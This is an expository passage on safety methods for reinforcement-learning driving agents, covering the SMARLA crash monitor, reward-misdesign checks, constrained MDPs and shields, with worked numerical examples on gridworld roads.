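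The agent learned by deep Q-learning, like the networks in Racetrack. The monitor, called SMARLA, uses only the agent's estimated return for each action, so it needs no access to the network's weights or to a model of the road. It works as follows:

1. At each step, it divides the agent's five estimates by 0.2 and rounds them up. States with the same five results count as one abstract state.
2. It records which abstract states the agent has visited so far in the drive.
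3. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, estimates from this record the probability that the drive will end in a crash.
4. It raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that probability goes above 50%.

The rounding reduced 115,730 distinct states to 136. Like the time-to-collision array, it turns a continuous road into a short list of situations, but it groups states by the agent's estimate of their value instead of by where the other cars are.

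Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on 4,000 drives, 222 of which ended in a crash, and tested it on another 1,000, in which the trained agent crashed 59 times. The monitor predicted 40 of those crashes, missed 19 and raised 46 false alarms. On average it gave its warning around the fourth step, about three steps before the crash, though in the worst case it left only one step.

These figures are less impressive than the precision and recall of over 96% that the researchers also report. Those percentages are weighted averages over safe and unsafe drives, and safe drives are much more common. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be wrong about 59 drives, while SMARLA was wrong about 65, with 19 missed crashes and 46 false alarms. SMARLA is still more useful if needless interventions, such as unnecessary braking, do little harm, because a missed crash is far worse.

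On two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill, the monitor predicted every violation. The researchers suspect that it had too little information on the highway. A record of visited states doesn't preserve their order, and a crash that develops in seven steps leaves only a short record. When they counted how often the agent had visited each abstract state, predictions late in the drive improved, but false alarms rose from 46 to 67.

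One of the crashes shows the effect of the default incentives. The agent moved to the rightmost lane, where it earns the lane bonus, and sped up to pass other cars. A slower car then appeared ahead of it. The estimated crash probability began to rise at step 12 and passed 50% at step 14. The agent kept closing in and hit the car.

The researchers let every drive continue after the alarm went off so they could check the predictions. We therefore don't know how many of the 40 crashes an intervention would have prevented. Slowing down or changing lane may well be enough with three steps left, but with one step left the outcome depends on the gap and on whether the next lane is free.

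The monitor also depends on the agent's own estimates, and can recognise a dangerous situation if they look as they did before earlier crashes. But an agent that has never met a certain hazard may rate it as ordinary road, much as the reward models on the Alberta road predicted no penalty for an obstacle in a lane. Its estimates would then give the monitor no sign of danger. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor in the same kind of traffic they had trained it in, so their results don't cover this case.

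The agent crashed in 5.9% of drives, or roughly 0.2% of steps, close to the break-even rate of 0.25%. The crashes might be mistakes or risks that the reward function made worth taking. The agent's speed would help distinguish the two, but Zolfagharian and colleagues report only how long it survived. Users of highway-env can change the number of lanes, the traffic density, the length of the drive and the crash penalty, so crash rates from two studies are comparable only if these settings match and both studies report the agent's speed.

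## Penalties, cost limits and shields compared

The six environments differ in what a crash costs the agent and in what the agent can do to prevent one.

| Environment | Actions | How speed works | What the agent sees | Reward for progress | Price of a crash | Does a crash end the drive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta road | accelerate, brake, cruise, change lane left or right | 0 to 3 cells per step, with a one-step delay | two rows ahead | +1 per cell | −2 × speed | no |
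| Racetrack (Sutton and Barto's rules) | −1, 0 or +1 to the velocity in each direction | momentum, and some actions fail | its position and velocity on a fixed track | −1 per step until the finish | return to the start | no |
| GridDrive | a direction and a speed | free choice at every step | properties of the neighbouring cells, but not the speed limit | up to 1 per new cell | −1 for breaking the limit | yes |
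| Five-lane road | straight, left, right | fixed | nearest car and cat in its own and neighbouring lanes | +0.5 per step straight ahead | −20 for a car, 0 for a cat | unclear |
| POSGGym Driving | accelerate, decelerate, turn left or right, do nothing | reverse, stop, 1 or 2 cells per step | three cells ahead, one behind, one on each side | up to 0.5 on the way and 0.5 on arrival | −1 for both cars | yes, for the cars involved |
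| highway-env | left lane, right lane, faster, slower, idle | 20, 25 or 30 m/s | the nearest vehicles | up to 0.5 per step for speed and lane | −1 | yes |

The penalties are hard to compare until they are converted into progress. At top speed on the Alberta road, the penalty for a crash equals the reward the agent earns in two steps. On the five-lane road, the penalty for hitting a car equals the reward for 40 steps of straight driving, and there is no penalty for hitting a cat. In POSGGym, the penalty equals the reward for a whole trip. In highway-env, the crash penalty before rescaling equals the reward for two of the best steps, but a crash also ends the drive, and the lost future reward can matter much more than the penalty.

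The car can stand still on the Alberta road, in POSGGym and in the version of Racetrack that Gros and colleagues used. In GridDrive, highway-env and the five-lane task, the car always moves, so the agent can't avoid risk by stopping.

### Crashing, parking and arriving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose a way to check a reward function without training an agent. They add up the rewards in each of three cases: the car crashes halfway to its destination, stays parked, or arrives safely. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive certain to end in a crash, so the crash should have the lowest total and the safe arrival the highest.

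The three totals also determine how much risk the reward function accepts. If $c$ is the probability of a crash, setting out is worth as much as staying parked when

$$G_{\text{park}} = (1-c)\,G_{\text{arrive}} + c\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

which gives

$$c = \frac{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{park}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

At any lower crash probability, the agent does better by driving. People make a similar judgment when they stay at home in a snowstorm.

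Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten in depth. They could calculate the total reward for nine of the ten, and in seven of those, crashing had a higher total than staying parked.

They converted the accepted risk into distance per collision to compare it with human driving. If a reward function accepts a 10% crash probability on a 1 km trip, for example, the car completes nine trips for every one that ends in a crash halfway, which is 9.5 km per collision. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

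The human figures are rough because they include only collisions reported to the police, and because the researchers estimated a drunk driver's risk by multiplying a sober driver's by 37. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Still, a 2,000-fold gap is too large for these problems to explain.

The test measures how much risk is worth taking under a reward function, and a trained agent may take less. On the Alberta road, for instance, the agent always gets more reward by moving into a free lane than by hitting a visible obstacle. The measured risk matters when the agent would have to give up a lot of progress to avoid a crash.

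### The test on two of the gridworlds

In POSGGym Driving, a safe trip earns 1 and a parked car earns 0. A car that crashes halfway has earned 0.25 for progress and loses 1, for a total of −0.75. The order is right, but the accepted crash probability is

$$c = \frac{1 - 0}{1 + 0.75} \approx 57\%.$$

A driver that crashed on every second trip would earn more than one that stayed parked. To lower the accepted crash probability to 1%, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 1 to about 99.

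The Alberta road has no destination, so suppose a trip of 30 cells at speed 3. A safe trip earns 30 and a parked car earns 0. Even if a crash halfway ended the trip, the car would earn 15 for progress and lose 6 for the crash, for a total of 9, which is more than it would earn by staying parked.

On the actual road the drive continues after a crash, so crashing loses the agent even less reward. The expected reward per step at speed $v$ is $v(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a crash in that step, so driving is better than parking if the car crashes in fewer than half of its steps. At top speed, an agent that hit an obstacle every seven cells would still earn more than one that parked.

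The result also depends on trip length. If a crash ended the Alberta drive after five cells, the total would be −1, which would correctly rank the crash below parking. To keep that order on longer trips, a designer would have to raise the fixed penalty.

### Why designers don't simply raise the penalty

If the penalty is high, an agent that still drives badly may do best by staying parked, as Gros and colleagues saw in Racetrack. Knox and colleagues respond to this objection to high penalties by arguing that the correct penalty shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small penalty and gradually raise it to its proper value.

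In practice, designers usually choose rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues studied ten publications in depth, and eight had authors who explained how they had chosen their rewards. All eight had kept adjusting them until the agent drove satisfactorily. A penalty chosen this way partly reflects the learning algorithm and the length of training, so it may not suit another agent on the same road.

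A single flat penalty is also the same for a scrape and a fatal collision. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes several alternatives, including a penalty proportional to $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the speed at impact. If the Alberta designers had used this formula and kept the penalty of 2 at speed 1, a crash at speed 3 would subtract about 12.7 instead of 6. The break-even crash probability at top speed would fall from one in six to about one in thirteen.

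Abouelazm and colleagues also recommend penalising risky driving before any collision, for example when the time to collision is short. This gives the agent feedback much more often than crashes do. Knox and colleagues are warier of rewards based on how the agent drives instead of on outcomes. They found such rewards in at least 13 of the 19 publications, including one for keeping away from other vehicles and one that penalised every lane change, which could discourage an agent from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. A time-to-collision penalty is easier to defend because it tracks danger more closely, but a designer should still check that it doesn't change which drives get the highest total reward.

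### A limit instead of a price

In a constrained MDP, the designer sets a limit on harm and lets the learning algorithm find the price. During training, the program multiplies the cost $C$ by a number $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the reward $R$, so the agent maximises

$$R - \lambda C.$$

After each round of training, the program compares the average cost $\bar{C}$ with the limit $d$ and adjusts the multiplier:

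$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar{C} - d)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. While harm exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and crashes are penalized more heavily. When harm is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

Suppose the agent on the Alberta road earns 1 per cell and each crash has a cost of 1, which is multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracted from the reward. The agent crashes in 1% of steps at speed 3, and we assume for now that it never crashes at speed 2. The limit allows crashes in at most 0.2% of steps. Speed 3 is better while $3 - 0.01\lambda > 2$, so the agent drives at speed 3 until $\lambda$ reaches 100.

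With $\eta = 2{,}500$, each round at speed 3 raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by 20 and each round at speed 2 lowers it by 5. $\lambda$ climbs to 100 in five rounds and then fluctuates around that value, with one round at speed 3 for every four at speed 2. On average, the agent crashes in 0.2% of steps, which is exactly the limit, and covers 2.2 cells per step.

The designer did not have to guess that the crash penalty should be 100 points. An ordinary agent with the Alberta penalty of 6 would always have driven at speed 3, because $3 - 0.06$ is well above 2.

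However, the last policy in this process would be a poor choice, because it drives at a constant speed of either 3 or 2. Only the mixture of rounds meets the limit without driving more slowly than necessary. The agent also exceeds the limit while it learns. If each round lasts 1,000 steps, it crashes about 50 times before the multiplier first reaches 100.

### How an average hides a severe crash

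A limit on average cost doesn't distinguish frequent minor harm from rare severe harm. If a scraped bumper counts as 1 unit of harm and a serious injury as 100, a limit of 0.1 units per drive allows either one scraped bumper every 10 drives or one serious injury every 1,000.

| Policy | Crashes | Average harm per drive | Average harm in the worst 1% of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | a scrape in 1 drive out of 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
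| Fast | a serious injury in 1 drive out of 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

Both policies meet the limit exactly, so the agent chooses the fast one, which earns more reward. If the cost counted crashes instead of harm, the fast policy would look a hundred times safer.

A limit on the average cost of the worst 1% of drives would separate the slow policy from the fast one. This again uses conditional value at risk, but applies it to the luck of each drive instead of to competing reward models. With a limit of 2, the slow policy passes and the fast one fails. Checking this limit is harder, because a researcher needs about 10,000 simulated drives to see ten of the serious injuries.

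Discounting can also understate harm that happens late. If the program discounts cost by a factor of 0.99 per step, a crash after 100 steps counts about 37% as much as one at the start. An agent could therefore meet a limit on discounted cost partly by delaying crashes.

An agent can keep within even a simple cost limit only as well as it can estimate its costs. Poor estimates are probably why the risk-budget agent in highway-env exceeded a budget of zero.

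### Blocking actions in advance

A shield prevents the agent from taking certain actions at all, however much reward they promise. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute it before training from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The model has to include everything that could happen, but it doesn't need probabilities. The computation works like a game in which the environment tries to make the agent break the rule:

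1. The program marks every state in which the agent has broken the rule.
2. It marks every other state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. It repeats the previous step until it finds no more states to mark.
4. During driving, the shield allows an action only if it can't lead to a marked state.

The repetition makes the shield look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A rule that blocked only the last step over the cliff would not help a car that could no longer stop.

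The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Replacement works even with an agent that has finished training. However, an agent trained with a replacement shield may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several environments, including one where a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. In each step, the car moved three pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees. The shield received information about walls within 60 pixels, which left the car 20 steps to react, enough for a quarter turn, which takes 12. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded agent, which was still crashing at the end of training.

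They also tested two gridworlds where a robot had to visit coloured areas in order. One had bombs that the robot could stand on for only two steps in a row, and the other had a moving opponent. Computing the shields took two seconds or less. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. In the world with the bombs, an unshielded agent with large penalties also failed to reach the highest score, which again suggests that raising a penalty isn't a good substitute for blocking the action.

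The results are strong, but the gridworld shields used exact models of their environments. The experiments show that a shield works when its model is right, but they provide little evidence of how much model error it can tolerate.

### A shield for the Alberta road

Suppose the car must never hit an obstacle or leave the road, and a lane change again moves the car sideways first. The shield uses a simple model that omits the off-road columns and in which an obstacle can appear in either lane whenever a new row comes into view.

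Working backwards from the crashes gives this table:

| Speed | Obstacle positions from which the car may be forced to break the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | one row ahead in the car's lane, with another level with the car in the other lane |
| 2 | anywhere ahead in the car's lane, or two rows ahead in the other lane |
| 3 | every arrangement, including an empty road |

The strict entry for speed 2 is justified because a car that swerves around one obstacle can still be forced into a collision. Suppose the car is in the left lane with an obstacle two rows ahead and nothing in the right lane. The agent changes lane, and the car moves one row forward. The left obstacle is now one row ahead, and a new obstacle may have appeared two rows ahead in the right lane. If one has, the car hits it even if the agent brakes, because the car still moves two rows, and changing back makes the car hit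 the old obstacle.

An obstacle two rows ahead in the other lane is dangerous for a similar reason. If the agent brakes, the obstacle ends up level with the car. A new obstacle may then be directly in front, so the car can neither go forward nor change lanes.

The shield must therefore block these actions:

- accelerating at speed 1, because an obstacle could come into view in the car's lane just as it reaches speed 2;
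- cruising at speed 1 with an obstacle two rows ahead in the car's lane and another one row ahead in the other lane;
- accelerating from a standstill with an obstacle directly ahead and another beside the car;
- any move that would hit a visible obstacle or leave the road.

A car that starts at rest can never go faster than speed 1, which is one cell per step and a third of the top speed.

A more detailed model would let the shield be slightly less restrictive. If there are obstacles ahead on both sides of the road, no new ones can appear in the lanes until those obstacles have scrolled out of view, so the shield could briefly allow speed 2.

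### What the lost speed buys

The earlier cost-limit example treated speed 2 as crash-free. The shield shows that it isn't, but doesn't show how often a car that keeps to speed 2 would have to hit something or leave the road. If each newly visible lane cell has a 1% chance of containing an obstacle, this happens roughly once every 2,500 rows.

These events happen about once in 2,500 rows, or on 0.08% of steps, which is within the cost limit of 0.2%. With the ordinary Alberta rewards, a crash at speed 2 subtracts 4 points, so the events would subtract less than 0.002 points per row on average even if they were all crashes. An agent guided by the penalty would never halve its speed to prevent them. The shield would halve the speed even if they happened once in a million rows, because its model includes which events are possible but not how likely they are.

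The shielded car can also get stuck for good. Two obstacles that are side by side or diagonally adjacent leave no route through the two lanes. The car can then only stop or, at speed 1, switch back and forth between the lanes without moving forward. On an endless road, such an arrangement will eventually appear. The shield still works as intended, since the car never breaks the rule.

The exact wording of the rule matters just as much. Suppose it forbids hitting obstacles but lets the car leave the road. The off-road column beside a blocked lane is always clear, so the agent can escape every visible obstacle at speed 2, and the car can't get stuck. Speed 3 would still be forbidden if a new obstacle can appear as soon as an old one goes out of view, because braking from that speed takes the car through a row the agent hasn't seen.

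### Limited vision and unreliable brakes

Most of the lost speed is due to the agent's short view. If the shield relied only on braking, it would have to keep enough clear road ahead for the car to stop even after one more step at its present speed. At speed $v$, this requires

$$v + \frac{v(v+1)}{2}$$

visible rows, which is 2 rows at speed 1, 5 at speed 2 and 9 at speed 3. The Alberta agent sees exactly enough for speed 1. Giving it a longer view would do more for its speed than changing its reward.

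In Racetrack, a shield that guaranteed no crashes would be almost useless. Every action can fail, and any number of failures can occur in a row, so a moving car might continue straight until it hits a wall. The shield would therefore keep the car parked unless it could reach the finish in a straight line. A useful shield would have to allow some small probability of a crash, so its designers would need to know how often actions fail. It would then have the same weakness as the networks that Gros and colleagues tested. If it is designed for a 20% failure rate and the true rate is 50%, it allows speeds that are too high.

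### When the model is wrong or learned

A designer could build a shield for the Alberta road from a model of the familiar world, where obstacles appear only beside the road. In that model the car can't crash in either lane, so the shield would allow top speed. On the novel road, the car could then hit an obstacle in the row it can't see.

The shield constructed by Alshiekh and colleagues stops restricting the agent's actions when the agent observes something that the shield's model excludes, because it treats the game as already won. They justify this by saying that a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. They call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but consider it unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the situation.

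An agent might learn the model from experience instead. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a shield with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated with it.

With a learned model, the designer still has to decide how to treat events that haven't happened yet. If the shield rules them out, it has the same flaw as the shield from the familiar world. If it allows for any event, an obstacle could appear directly in front of a moving car, so the only safe policy is to stay parked.

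A useful shield needs an intermediate assumption, such as that obstacles seen beside the road might also appear on it, but only in newly visible rows. The agent would have to generalise about where hazards can occur, much as some of the Alberta reward models generalised about the penalty for a collision. Mohammedalamen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agent the true transition probabilities for the novel road. A designer could have used those probabilities to build a shield that kept the car away from obstacles in the lanes without a reward model, but would have had to specify in advance that hitting them was forbidden.
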